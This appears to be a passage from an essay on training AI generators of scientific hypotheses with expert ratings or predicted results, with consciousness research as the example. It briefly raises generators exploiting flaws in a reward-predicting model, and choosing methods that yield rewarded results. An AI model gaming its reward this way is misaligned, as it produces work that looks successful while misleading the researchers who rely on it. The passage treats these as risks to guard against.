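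A developer could avoid some of this by training a separate reward model for each camp and selecting ideas that either camp rates highly, in equal numbers. This would preserve the disagreement, but each camp would have to supply enough ratings for its own model. By the earlier estimate, this would take about 600 hours of expert time in total.

Another safeguard could be to divide the work as in Ferrante and colleagues' study. Proponents of the two theories helped plan that study, but researchers with no stake in either collected and analysed the data. Here, the two camps could agree on the coding key and rate the ideas, while neutral researchers trained the generators and classified the proposals. Raters drawn only from the two camps would still miss assumptions that both share, so some should come from outside.

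### Rewarding results

Developers could also train one generator on experts' ratings of ideas and another on the results of testing those ideas. If the first generator proposed more hypotheses that fit the experts' existing views, training on approval would have added a bias that the results did not support. Developers could then correct this by using only the second generator.

Carrying out every idea is usually too expensive, so a model that predicts results might have to provide the reward. Wen and colleagues trained such a model on 6,000 past comparisons and suggest using it as a reward. It reached 77% accuracy on later published work. On unpublished ideas it was right in 21 of 33 cases, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out luck. A generator trained against it could also learn to exploit its mistakes, as generators have done with models of approval.

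A predictor can learn only from ideas that have been tested, and a dominant school of thought tests more of its own, so past results can be skewed toward that school. In consciousness research, a generator rewarded for results that support a theory could also learn to choose methods that tend to produce them. To avoid this, developers would need to reward it for correctly predicting the results of experiments whose methods supporters of rival theories had accepted in advance. Few fields have many such experiments.
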